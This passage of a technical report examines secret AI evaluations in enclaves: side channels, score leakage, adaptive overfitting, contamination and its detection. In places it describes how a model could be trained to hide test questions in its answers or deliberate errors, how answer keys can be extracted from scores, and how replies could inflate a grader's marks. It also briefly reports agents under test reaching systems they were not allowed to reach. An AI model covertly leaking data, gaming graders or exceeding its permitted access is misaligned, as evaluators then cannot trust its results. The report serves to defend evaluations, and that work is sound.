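- **Saved attention caches.** Some systems move these caches to main memory or a disk to free space on the GPU. The caches contain numbers computed from the prompt, so an evaluator should protect them as carefully as the prompt itself.

Tests with agents can leave much more data behind, because agents keep notes, conversation histories and files. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) points out that an agent's external storage may be wholly or partly outside the protected boundary even when the agent runs in an enclave.

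Most of these copies are easy to prevent. The evaluator can require a system with no swap file, crash dumps or prompt logs, and check those settings in the software it approves. If the test needs a disk, the enclave can encrypt it with a random key that exists only in the enclave's memory and is destroyed at shutdown. These measures won't erase a log that the software has already sent elsewhere, or the host's own record of timings, message sizes and memory accesses. A host that recorded a TDXRay trace during the test could work out the questions weeks later.

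### What the defences cost

Changing the tokeniser is the most direct defence against TDXRay. Hornetz and colleagues tried replacing the tokeniser's table with a data-oblivious one, which makes all lookups appear the same from outside. Each lookup took 52 to 369 times as long, but still only microseconds, and they call the slowdown acceptable.

Lee and colleagues disagree, because people using a chatbot expect a quick reply. They found that even a tuned version of this approach made users wait 3.1 times as long on average for the first token. They built a faster method that keeps several shuffled copies of the table and prepares new copies while the GPU is working. Running in Intel TDX with an H100, it roughly doubled the wait for a 2,000-word prompt but added nothing at 100,000 words for three of the four models they tested.

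Either approach is practical for an evaluator. With Lee and colleagues' version, the wait for a 2,000-word prompt was about a quarter of a second, and a run of 1,000 such prompts would take about two minutes longer. It also needs 1.2 to 2.4 GB of extra memory. It isn't strictly constant-time, so its running time can still depend on the text, and it doesn't hide the prompt's length.

A still simpler option might be to tokenise the questions on the evaluator's own computer before encrypting them, and to turn the replies back into text there. The enclave would then handle only token numbers and wouldn't need the vulnerable tables. The model owner would have to share its tokeniser, unless it is already public. The model still has to look up each token number in its own table, so this works best when that table is on the GPU, where the host shouldn't be able to see which entries the model reads.

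| Defence | Main cost | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|
| Padding questions and replies | Extra tokens: about 12% for questions in the example above | The padded length, and the text itself if the tokeniser leaks |
| Sending everything in one batch | No live replies, so errors may come to light late | Total size and running time, and activity inside the machine |
| Data-oblivious tokeniser | About two extra minutes per 1,000 long prompts, plus engineering work | Length and processing time |
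| Tokenising on the evaluator's computer | The model owner must share its tokeniser | Length and processing time |
| Dedicated machine | Paying for capacity that nobody else can use | Everything the host itself can observe |

Defences that hide only one kind of information often fail. *Structural Decomposability of Encrypted Traffic Side-Channel Leakage* (2026) gives examples from research on web browsing, where attackers used timing to defeat padding, and packet sizes and directions to defeat random delays. McDonald and Bar Or found that random padding, grouping tokens together and injecting extra packets each made their attack on chatbots less accurate, but none stopped it completely. An evaluator should therefore combine padding with batching, and could also have the enclave wait until a fixed time to return results.

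A dedicated machine stops other customers from spying but does little to stop the host, which can still run TDXRay on it. If other customers are the only worry, a dedicated machine may not be necessary, because Song and colleagues found that their attack did no better than guessing when the two customers had separate memory controllers, the parts of a processor that manage access to main memory. An evaluator worried about a model owner that is also the host should spend money on a better tokeniser before paying for a dedicated machine.

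## What leaves the enclave with permission?

Even an enclave with no flaws or side channels has to release something for the test to be useful. Attestation identifies the code but doesn't show that it is harmless, so it can't show whether the release is safe. Allowlisting limits what hidden code can do, but it didn't cover all of the Gemini code in Google's pilot.

The model is even harder to audit than a program, because nobody can predict its every reply by reading its weights. A dishonest owner could in principle train it so that its answers secretly carry information about the test questions. The safety of an output therefore depends mainly on who receives it and how much information it can hold.

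### Who receives what

| Output | Usual recipient | What it reveals about the questions |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | Model owner, and often the public | Very little each time, but it adds up |
| Result for each question | Evaluator, sometimes the model owner | Much of the answer key |
| Full transcripts | Evaluator, sometimes the model owner | Almost everything |
| Error messages | Whoever maintains the software, often the model owner | Anything from a question's length to its full text |
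| Logs | Host | Whatever the program prints |
| Calls to an outside grading model | The company that runs the grader | Questions, rubrics and replies in full |
| Tool calls and internet access | Whoever runs the tool or website | Search terms, file names, possibly whole questions |

Full transcripts are safest with the evaluator, who already knows the questions. In the Gemini pilot, the evaluator, AVERI, decrypted and graded the outputs itself.

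Results for each question can give away the answers. If a model replies "yes" to all 1,000 questions in a yes/no test, a list of which replies were right gives the complete answer key. For four-option questions, three runs are enough. The model answers A throughout, then B, then C, and any question it never gets right must be D. The model owner would have the answers without the questions, but if the evaluator always used the same order, the owner could build a model that answers by position.

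Error messages and logs are easier to overlook. A "prompt too long" error reveals something about the prompt's length, and a detailed error report may include the prompt itself. The program can limit this leakage by releasing only a code from a fixed list. With eight possible codes, each error reveals at most three bits.

On Confidential Space, the Google service used in the pilot, whoever operates the machine can request that a program's printed output be sent to ordinary cloud logs. Google Cloud's *Workload metadata variables* lists this as off by default. Google Cloud's *Launch policies* says that the program's author can forbid it, and that the default policy allows it only on a debug version of the operating system. An evaluator therefore needs to check for a debug version before sending its key. NCC Group (2025), a security company, warned that people who write such checks may leave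 out the field that identifies a debug version.

### How much a score can reveal

A score on 1,000 yes/no questions has 1,001 possible values, so it reveals at most log₂(1,001), or about 10 bits, where one bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes/no question. The full answer key contains 1,000 bits, so recovering it from exact scores takes at least about 100 runs. If the enclave rounds scores to whole percentages, each run has only 101 possible scores and reveals at most 6.7 bits, which raises the minimum to about 150 runs.

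These figures assume that:

- "yes" and "no" are equally likely, and knowing one answer doesn't help with another;
- every run uses the same questions;
- the model owner controls the model's replies but learns only the score.

If 90% of the answers were "yes", the key would contain only about 469 bits, and the minimum would fall to 47 runs. But a real attempt would probably need more runs than the minimum, because a first set of random guesses would nearly always score between 450 and 550, so its score would carry only about 6 bits.

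A developer could benefit from learning only part of the answer key. In theory, 10 exact scores could reveal 100 answers. A model that would otherwise get 70% of those questions right would gain about 3 percentage points on the full test.

Scores would leak the questions themselves much more slowly than transcripts would. A dishonest model that knew most of the answers could get some wrong on purpose so that its score stood for one word on a prearranged list of 1,001. Leaking a 60-word question this way would take 60 runs. A list showing the result for each question could carry about 100 words in a single run, and a transcript could carry all the questions. An evaluator with a hazardous test set should worry more about transcripts and logs than about the score.

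### Learning a test from its scores

A developer can also adapt to a hidden test without trying to steal it, by repeatedly testing a model, changing it and keeping whatever raises the score. Some changes will raise the score only because they suit those particular questions. Statisticians call this adaptive overfitting, because each attempt depends on the results of earlier ones.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a deliberate version that works on competitions with yes/no answers. A participant submits many sets of random answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them on each question. Each set kept is right slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. By a rough calculation, the final score on a 1,000-question test would be 57% after 100 random submissions and 64% after 400. The participant has learned nothing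 about the subject and would still score about 50% on new questions.

Keeping the questions secret doesn't prevent this. A program inside the enclave could compute an arbitrary "yes" or "no" answer from the text of each question, and a later program could combine the versions that happened to score best, all without the model owner seeing a question.

The ARC puzzles show how quickly scores can build up. Four competitions between 2020 and 2024 used the same 100 hidden tasks, and *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) estimates that participants received about 10,000 scores on them. A random guess at an ARC puzzle reveals much less than a guess at a yes/no question, because the answer is a whole grid of colours and the guess almost always fails. But even without reconstructing the tasks, teams could learn which kinds of program did well on them. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) proposed using one hidden set for scores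 during a competition and another for the final result, and the foundation now does this. The paper claims that this eliminates the risk of overfitting to the final set, but that would be true only if the organisers released few scores on it.

### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed a way to answer many questions about a hidden set while revealing little of it. Their reusable holdout compares a model's results on public and hidden data:

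1. The organiser sets a threshold, such as 4 percentage points, and a budget for how many times the model may exceed it.
2. If the public and hidden scores differ by less than the threshold, the developer receives only the public score. With 72% on the public set and 70% on the hidden one, the answer is 72%.
3. If they differ by more, the developer receives the hidden score with some random noise added, and the budget falls by one. With 80% and 70%, the answer is roughly 70%.
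4. When the budget runs out, the organiser stops answering.

The organiser also adds noise to the threshold, so that a developer can't find the hidden score by testing exactly where the answer changes.

Dwork and colleagues tried this on 10,000 hidden examples with random labels, where no method could truly do better than 50%. When an analyst repeatedly used an ordinary hidden set to choose variables, the reported accuracy was over 63%. With the reusable holdout, it stayed close to 50%.

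Blum and Hardt's Ladder is simpler and doesn't need a public set. It releases a new score, rounded to a multiple of a fixed margin, only if the model beats the developer's previous best by at least that margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. Suppose the margin is 5 points and the best score so far is 70%. The developer still sees 70% if the next model scores 73%, but sees 75% if it scores 76%. This keeps the developer from building on small improvements that came from luck. Another version sets the margin automatically by testing whether the improvement is bigger than chance would explain.

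In the random-guess attack, raising the number of submissions from 100 to 400 roughly doubles the score inflation under ordinary scoring, while the theoretical limit on the Ladder's error rises by less than 10%. Blum and Hardt reran a real competition with 1,785 usable submissions and got almost the same rankings as the organisers, so the Ladder did little harm to honest participants.

Neither method's mathematical guarantee is much use for a typical secret test. For 100 queries, a budget of one and a 95% chance of staying within 5 points of the truth, the formula in Dwork and colleagues' paper requires over five million hidden questions. With 1,000 questions and 100 submissions, the Ladder's formula guarantees accuracy only to within about 33 points. Both methods did far better in experiments than their guarantees, so they still seem worth using.

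The Ladder looks like the better choice for most secret tests because the reusable holdout needs public questions of similar difficulty, which a hazardous test may not have. ARC's public tasks were easier than its private ones, so even a model that had not overfitted to the public tasks might have used up the holdout's budget. But the Ladder hides any fall in performance, so the evaluator should keep a private record of the exact scores. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) also shows that the number of test questions needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. An evaluator should therefore apply the Ladder to a whole company, not to each model separately.

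### Choosing the best of 27 models

Even if no question leaks, developers can also inflate a result by testing several versions of a model and publishing only the best score. The best-known evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site let developers keep the scores of unreleased versions private. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private versions there before it released Llama 4.

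Even identical models get different scores by chance. Singh and colleagues submitted two copies of the same model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. In either case, a developer that could publish only the higher score would gain an advantage.

The size of that advantage is disputed. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the two identical models' margins of error overlap, and that the paper's simulated gains depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much models vary. The paper gives the simulated gain as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Both sides have an interest in the dispute, since LMArena operates the site and several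 of the paper's researchers work at Cohere, which competes on it.

LMArena also argues that the advantage fades as people cast new votes. Under its policy (LMArena, 2025), a model tested before release has a preliminary score until enough new votes arrive. A fixed secret test lacks this correction, because rerunning the same model on the same questions mostly reproduces the same error in its score. Suppose a developer tests 27 equally good versions, each with a true accuracy of 70%, on 1,000 questions. If their scores varied independently, the highest score would be about 3 points too high on average. That can easily decide which model comes first, though the real effect would probably be smaller because similar models tend to fail the same questions.

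### Why agent tests are harder to seal

A question-and-answer test can return all its output in one encrypted file. But an agent needs to act during the test, perhaps by searching the web, installing software or attacking a practice computer. Each action sends out text the model generated, and a 20-word search query can hold at least as much information as 20 exact scores.

Even if the developer is honest, an agent that gets stuck on a secret task might leak it by pasting it into a search engine. In 2026, AI developers disclosed that agents under test had accessed outside systems that they weren't supposed to reach.

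The safest arrangement is to give the agent tools with no route to the internet. For a programming task, the evaluator can supply the project and all the packages it needs. For a cyber task, it can build the target computers itself. Running these tools itself doesn't expose the questions, since the evaluator already knows them. The main drawback is the preparation required, because a missing package could make a capable agent fail.

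Some tasks can't be sealed this way without changing what they measure. A test of how well an agent researches a new subject online needs the live web, because the right page would be much easier to find in a frozen copy of a few hundred pages. The evaluator could allow only certain websites, but the operators of those sites would still see the agent's requests. It seems best to treat such tasks as exposed after one run and replace them.

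### Which limits are worth imposing

**Run limits** are the most useful protection against leaks through scores. Ten exact scores carry at most 100 bits, a tenth of the answer key in the yes/no example. An enclave makes the limit easier to enforce, because the evaluator can refuse to send the data key again. To stop developers from reporting only their best result, the evaluator should agree in advance to publish every score, as Singh and colleagues recommend for Chatbot Arena. They also suggest a public limit on private versions, such as three at a time for each company. Run limits do give a developer fewer chances to check whether a safety fix has worked, though it could use a separate set of questions for that.

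**Coarse scores** help only modestly. Rounding to whole percentages raises the theoretical minimum from 100 runs to just 150, but it loses little useful precision, since chance alone moves a score on 1,000 questions by a point or more. A pass/fail result reveals at most one bit and would raise the minimum to 1,000 runs.

Dwork and colleagues give another reason to prefer short outputs. If the earlier results contain *k* bits in total, the chance of a misleading result is at most 2ᵏ times what it would be for a model chosen without seeing them. If that chance starts at one in a million, it is still no more than about one in a thousand after ten pass/fail results, but ten exact scores contain too many bits for the formula to guarantee anything. Pass/fail results work well when a regulator only needs to know whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, but they are a poor way to compare models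 or follow their progress.

**A local grader** removes the need to send questions and rubrics to another company. The evaluator can run an open-weight grading model inside the enclave and release only the score, so nobody has to store thousands of hazardous replies. But the grader needs memory and adds software to review, and a reply might contain text that causes it to give too high a mark. For a few hundred replies, having the evaluator's staff grade them, as AVERI did, would be simpler. For a larger test, staff could check a random sample of the grader's decisions.

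**Reviewed release** means somebody checks an output before it leaves the enclave. Approving the code in advance, as both sides did in the 2024 pilot, isn't enough, because a harmless-looking program can still produce a revealing error message.

The evaluator is best placed to review anything going to the model owner or host, because it knows the questions and can recognise a leak. It could miss a hidden message in the results, so it should also limit their size. The model owner may want to review what goes to the evaluator, particularly if the test measures the model's internal workings, but the replies could reveal the questions. Fixed rules on the type and amount of data that may leave would avoid this. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a controlled exit of this kind for tests that examine a model's internal computations, but nobody has yet built and tested the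 component that would take the measurements.

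## Does hiding the questions prevent contamination?

Hiding the questions during the run does not prevent contamination that happened earlier. Even if an evaluator has closed every leak described so far, the model may still get an inflated score, because it could have learned the questions, or something close to them, before the test began.

### How far exposure raises scores

*Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined 31 open models and concluded that about half may have trained on the training questions from two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH. Trask and colleagues cite this as strong evidence of leakage in their case for enclaves, but developers may legitimately use training questions. The evidence that test questions had leaked was weaker. Qwen-1.8B, for example, could complete every sampled passage in 223 of GSM8K's training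 examples and 67 of MATH's, but in only 25 of MATH's test examples.

Knowing that a model has seen a question also doesn't show how much it gained from it. Newer studies measure this by contaminating models on purpose. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models (34 million to 344 million parameters) from scratch and mixed between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test, a set of 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions, into their training data.

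With up to 10 copies of the test in their training data, the models scored about the same as models trained without it. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to near the maximum, and any given number of copies raised larger models' scores more. But the test is about 1.4 million tokens long, so 100 copies made up roughly 2% of the largest model's training data. A secret test that leaked once into a commercial model's training data would be a far smaller share.

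The gains came from reciting solutions. When Schaeffer and colleagues changed the problems' wording or numbers, scores fell back to almost zero, the same as for uncontaminated models. The gains also shrank when solutions were long or when the model's words were sampled more randomly. But these models were too small to do competition mathematics, and the researchers acknowledge that memory and real ability could combine differently in a frontier model.

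Later training can reduce the score inflation that contamination causes. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, put five copies of test questions into the first 2 billion tokens of a 25-billion-token training run, using models with up to 4 billion parameters. Scores rose sharply and then declined, and by the end the inflation could be close to zero. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that fresh data reduced the inflation. These findings are less reassuring for questions that a company captures during a test, because it might use them in fine-tuning, near the end of training, when little fresh text follows.

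Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, measured the effect of fine-tuning models on the answers to 2,048 programming tasks. Each task had four options, and the right one depended on a private fact that nobody could work out from the task. Singh trained pairs of small add-ons for two models, using 64 training examples per task. Within each pair, each add-on was trained on the facts for a different half of the tasks, so every task could be given to one version of the model that had seen its answer and one that hadn't.

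Without exposure, the models got about 25% right, which is what guessing would get. Exposure added 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, depending on the model and programming language. These figures can't be used to correct contaminated scores in general, because they depend on Singh's settings, including how strongly each add-on influenced the model.

The gains persisted after the tasks were reworded, which seems to contradict the results on MATH. They probably persisted because each reworded task kept its original label and answer, so the model only had to recall which answer went with which label. On MATH, it had to reproduce a whole solution. A leaked answer key may therefore inflate scores more on a multiple-choice test than on one that requires long worked answers.

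### The route an enclave closes

An enclave is meant to stop a host from capturing the questions during a test and later training on them, whether on purpose or by mistake.

A large developer that trains on captured prompts by mistake probably gains little. The studies above suggest that one stray copy among trillions of tokens would barely change a score. Captured prompts also usually lack the correct answers, which makes them less useful for training. A company that wanted to benefit would have to work out the answers and train on them repeatedly, which it could do for a test it expected to face again.

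The enclave is most useful for measurement when the developer has a motive to cheat or the evaluator wants to reuse the same questions for years. If the questions are hazardous, preventing capture of the questions is worthwhile even if it would never have changed a score.

### Routes that stay open

In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) classify contamination by which remedies fail to stop it. They conclude that keeping questions unpublished blocks only one of five routes, in which the question itself reaches the training data. It blocks that route only if nobody has exposed the question before.

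An enclave can't undo earlier exposure, such as when a question went through an ordinary API last year or a contributor posted it online. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) points out that new public benchmarks are quickly copied into other repositories, forums and derived datasets. Developers' quality filters can then make leaked questions more common in training data, because a well-written question with an answer looks like good training text. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of English and French models, tested a filter used for another model, OLMo 2. If a developer kept only the top 5% of documents, this filter would make a leaked question about 20 times more likely to appear in a given batch of training data. A developer may also have used repeated scores to adapt to the test without seeing any questions.

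A question can be new and secret while its answer is in a public paper that the model has read. Angulo and colleagues give the example of a private genetics benchmark that is contaminated as soon as its owner writes it, because it is built from published case reports. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) describes an indirect route, in which a larger model may have memorised the source documents and passed their content on in the practice problems it generated for a smaller one. In that study, training added 5.6 and 5.9 points on two sets of physics problems adapted from public sources and 5.7 points on a private benchmark. The training therefore didn't favour the exposed problems, but this doesn't show that the model's starting scores were free of contamination.

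Whether seeing an answer during training counts as contamination depends on what the test is meant to measure. It spoils a test of reasoning, because the model can recall the answer instead of working it out. It matters much less for a test of dangerous knowledge, because a model that can recite a hazardous procedure from a published paper is still dangerous.

Hidden questions can still be contaminated if their writers reuse material. An expert who has to write 50 hard questions may adapt some from an old exam or from their own teaching. A writer who uses a language model to draft questions may get back something the model memorised. Typing a secret question into a search engine to check for this exposes it, so the evaluator could search a downloaded copy of the web instead. The evaluator could also ask writers to declare their sources.

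Other people may have independently written questions that ask the same thing as a hidden one in different words. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and Grietzer (2026) searched the public training data of the Olmo models for such near-duplicates. They found them for 76% of the test questions in CodeForces, a set of competition programming problems, and for all of those in MBPP, a set of simpler programming tasks.

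In one study, fine-tuning models on near-duplicates of some of a benchmark's questions raised their scores on other questions from the same benchmark by up to 22 percentage points, or 10 to 11 points at realistic rates of contamination. The gains mostly didn't carry over to similar benchmarks, and training on questions that were only related produced no such gain. This is the strongest evidence against relying on secrecy alone, because the models improved on questions they had never seen in any form. But the effect varied between benchmarks, and a small expert test may have few near-duplicates in circulation.

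A developer can train a model for a test's known topic or format without seeing the test's questions. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, the company trained the model on public training and test puzzles from ARC-AGI-1. The published score came from the semi-private puzzles, which the company didn't train on. The company disclosed this and the rules allow it, but the score measures how well the model does on such puzzles after practice, and it may do worse on an unfamiliar kind of puzzle.

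Angulo and colleagues suggest checking whether a model has learned a familiar pattern instead of the intended skill by changing names and numbers in the questions or adding irrelevant details, then reporting the scores on both the original and altered versions. A large drop suggests that the model has learned the pattern. An evaluator can run this check inside an enclave if someone has confirmed that the altered questions still have correct answers.

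A related failure happens during the test, when an agent finds the answer instead of working it out. Blocking the internet prevents it from looking the answer up online, but the evaluator may have included the answer with the task. For example, a programming task can include the project's version history with the later fix still in it. An enclave would protect that history from the host, but the model could still read it.

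### What secrecy makes harder to check

Developers remove public benchmarks from their training data by searching for them. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes this procedure for a family of open-source models of the same name. The developers indexed every sequence of eight tokens in 208 benchmarks, then scanned their training documents for matches. In the worst-affected part of the data, 0.026% of documents had matches. The developers removed the documents that matched the 18 benchmarks on which they report results.

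An honest developer can't search its training data for a secret test's questions and remove them, because it doesn't have the questions. An accidental copy of a secret test is therefore more likely to stay in the training data than an accidental copy of a public one. Outsiders can't find the copy of the secret test either, even when the developer publishes all its training data.

Canary strings are meant to help with this problem. A canary string is a unique marker that the evaluator puts in the test files so that developers can filter out any document containing it. The evaluator can give the marker to every developer without revealing any questions. According to the LessWrong post *reasons to care about canary strings*, researchers introduced the idea in 2022 with BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks.

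The marker works only if it leaks with the questions. It would probably still be there if someone uploaded the whole file to a public website, but not if someone typed a question into a forum from memory or photographed a screen. An ordinary API request contains only the prompt, so a copy in the host's logs wouldn't include the marker unless the evaluator added it to each question. That would help an honest developer filter its logs, but it would also let a dishonest one identify the test requests.

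A developer also has to choose to use the filter. A model that can recite the marker has seen a document containing it, but that document may have been a discussion of the benchmark rather than the test itself. Canary strings take almost no effort to add, so evaluators may as well include them, but the absence of a marker is very weak evidence that a test hasn't leaked.

### Searching private training data

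An overlap search like K2-Horizon's needs access to both the questions and the training data, but in a secret test of a commercial model, these belong to different organisations.

OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs' training data* describes a demonstration that solved half of this problem. The research group EleutherAI held a private collection of over 200,000 documents, and an outsider searched it for documents about three biological agents without being able to read it. EleutherAI approved the search program, inspected the roughly 60 documents it flagged, and released only a summary. The search found 79% of the relevant documents for one bacterium but only 57% for influenza, and most of the documents it flagged for influenza were irrelevant.

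This procedure protected the documents but not the search terms, which EleutherAI could read. In a secret test, the search terms would be the questions themselves, so the search would have to run in an enclave that received encrypted questions from the evaluator and training data from the developer. An index of 500 questions is small, but a large developer would have to pass trillions of tokens through the enclave.

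The results would need protection too, because a developer that saw the matching documents would learn roughly what the questions were. The enclave should therefore give the developer no more than the number of matches. The evaluator could receive the IDs of the affected questions and retire those questions.

Even then, the evaluator would have to trust that the developer had supplied all its training data. OpenMined leaves verifying this to future work. The search would also miss paraphrases and translations, a limitation *K2-Horizon* reports in its own method.

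### Looking for familiarity in the model

Likelihood tests examine the model instead of its training data. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the tokens in text it has trained on tend to get higher ones. Researchers often summarise these probabilities as perplexity, which is lower when the probabilities are higher. If the model gave every token of an answer a probability of 25%, the perplexity would be 4, compared with 1.25 if it gave each token 80%.

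Low perplexity alone is weak evidence of contamination, because some questions are easy to predict. Xu and colleagues therefore had ChatGPT reword each benchmark and compared the model's predictions on the original and reworded versions. If the model is much better at predicting the original, it may have seen that exact wording. An evaluator would have to reword a secret test on their own computer or in the enclave, because using ChatGPT would mean sending it the questions.

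These tests need the model's token probabilities, which many commercial APIs don't provide. An enclave that already holds the weights and the questions could calculate them and release one number. An evaluator who can see only the model's replies can instead give it the start of a question and check whether it reproduces the rest word for word.

Likelihood tests are unreliable. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) cites evidence that modern models often give similar probabilities to text they have seen and text they haven't. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) tried existing methods on benchmarks and models that had gone through several stages of training, and the methods succeeded in only 201 of 335 cases. That success rate is too low to justify certifying a test as clean or accusing a developer of cheating.

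Schaeffer and colleagues also mention a method based on the order of the questions. Suppose the evaluator shuffles its test file 99 times and measures the probability the model assigns to each version, including the original. If the model has never seen the file, and the original order was random, the original has a 1 in 100 chance of being the most probable. The method therefore has a known false-alarm rate, but it detects only leaks that preserve the order, such as a copy of the whole file.

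| Method | Access needed | Could it run in an enclave? | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap search | Questions and training data | Yes, if the developer supplies the data | Paraphrases, translations and any data left out |
| Likelihood | Questions and token probabilities | Yes, alongside the ordinary test | Exposure that later training has obscured |
| Question order | Original file and token probabilities | Yes | Questions copied one at a time |
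| Completing questions | Questions and the model's replies | Yes | Answers the model knows but doesn't recite |
| Public and hidden scores | Scores on two sets of similar difficulty | Yes | Inflation that affects both sets equally |

### Comparing public and hidden scores

As with ARC's puzzles and FrontierMath, a lower score on hidden questions than on exposed ones can be a sign of contamination. The best-known example of this comparison is *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024). For this Scale AI study, people wrote 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K without help from language models. Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems than on GSM8K, but the leading models of the time did about equally well on both.

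Most of the work went into making the new problems as difficult as those in GSM8K. People who tried to pick out the one new problem among five succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Others solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems or 4.4 new ones in 15 minutes. Two language models that predated GSM8K also did about equally well on both sets.

An invented example shows why these checks matter. A model gets 84% on 500 public questions and 78% on 500 hidden ones, a gap of 6 points. Allowing for chance in the choice of questions, the standard error of the gap is

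√(0.84 × 0.16 ÷ 500 + 0.78 × 0.22 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.025, or 2.5 points.

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the 6-point gap, from about 1 to 11 points. The gap is probably real, but contamination is only one possible cause. If the hidden questions were 3 points harder, contamination would have to explain only the other 3 points, with an interval from about −2 to 8, so the evaluator couldn't rule out that contamination had no effect. Measuring the gap to within 2 points would take about 2,900 questions in each set, far more than most expert tests have.

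A gap of zero doesn't prove that the scores are clean either. Spiesberger and colleagues' experiments suggest that near-duplicates and practice with the format can raise both scores by the same amount.

The comparison can also test whether the hidden set has leaked. Zhang and colleagues had to send their problems through commercial APIs, so they held back a few problems that no model had received. If a later model does much better on the used questions than on the reserve, the used ones may have reached its training data. With an enclave, the evaluator could reuse the reserve, but the reserve needs to be fairly large. With 500 used questions, 50 in reserve and scores around 78%, chance alone could produce a gap of 12 points.

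### Records that support a claim of "unseen"

No test can prove that a model was never exposed to a question, so evaluators who claim their questions are unseen should publish the history behind that claim. Few do. Angulo and colleagues audited 38 system cards, benchmark papers and third-party reports. Only 5% fully described their controls against direct exposure, and none addressed all five routes. These rates are rough because the two people who coded the documents often disagreed.

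The table gives invented records for a secret chemistry test.

| Record | Example | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Five chemists wrote 400 questions in March 2026, and 150 of them draw on published papers | Which answers a model could have read elsewhere |
| Past exposures | All 400 went through company A's API on 10 June 2026, with zero data retention; 200 ran in an enclave at company B on 2 September | Who could have copied which questions, and when |
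| Training cut-off | Company A's new model trained on data up to August 2026, according to the company | Whether the model could have learned from an earlier exposure |
| Retirement | 1 June 2027, or after ten runs | How long anyone should rely on the test |

The evaluator can't be certain that the questions are new to company A's model. The company received them in June and continued training until August, so the evaluator has to rely on its promise not to keep them. If training had ended in February, before the chemists wrote any questions, the model couldn't have been trained on them, but its training data could still have included the published papers behind 150 of them.

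The exposure log should list completed tests, failed runs and questions sent to an outside grading model, and show whether each exposure included the answers. The training cut-off needs to cover fine-tuning, since all the exposure in *LeakScale* happened at that stage. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends recording the time between a benchmark's release and the model's cut-off, the detection methods used and their false-alarm rates.

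Developers usually report their own cut-off dates, and they can make mistakes about training data. Anthropic first stated that the only ARC-AGI-1 data it had used to train Claude Opus 4.5 was the public training set, then corrected this to include the public test set. A developer could give stronger evidence by publishing a hash of the finished weights before the evaluator writes its questions. The enclave could check the model against that hash when loading it, so nobody would have to rely on the developer's reported date.

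On Angulo and colleagues' disclosure form, evaluators can answer "unknown" with a reason: nobody outside could verify the information, nobody checked, or it is confidential. This is better than a blank field because readers can see whether the evaluator could have done more.

The evaluator should set the retirement date before the first run, or it may be tempted to keep using a test that has become easy or widely exposed. Zhang and colleagues committed to releasing their problems in June 2025, or earlier if three unrelated open models reached 95%. Releasing the questions also lets outsiders search training data for them. If the questions are hazardous, the owner could instead give them and the exposure log to independent reviewers when it retires the set.
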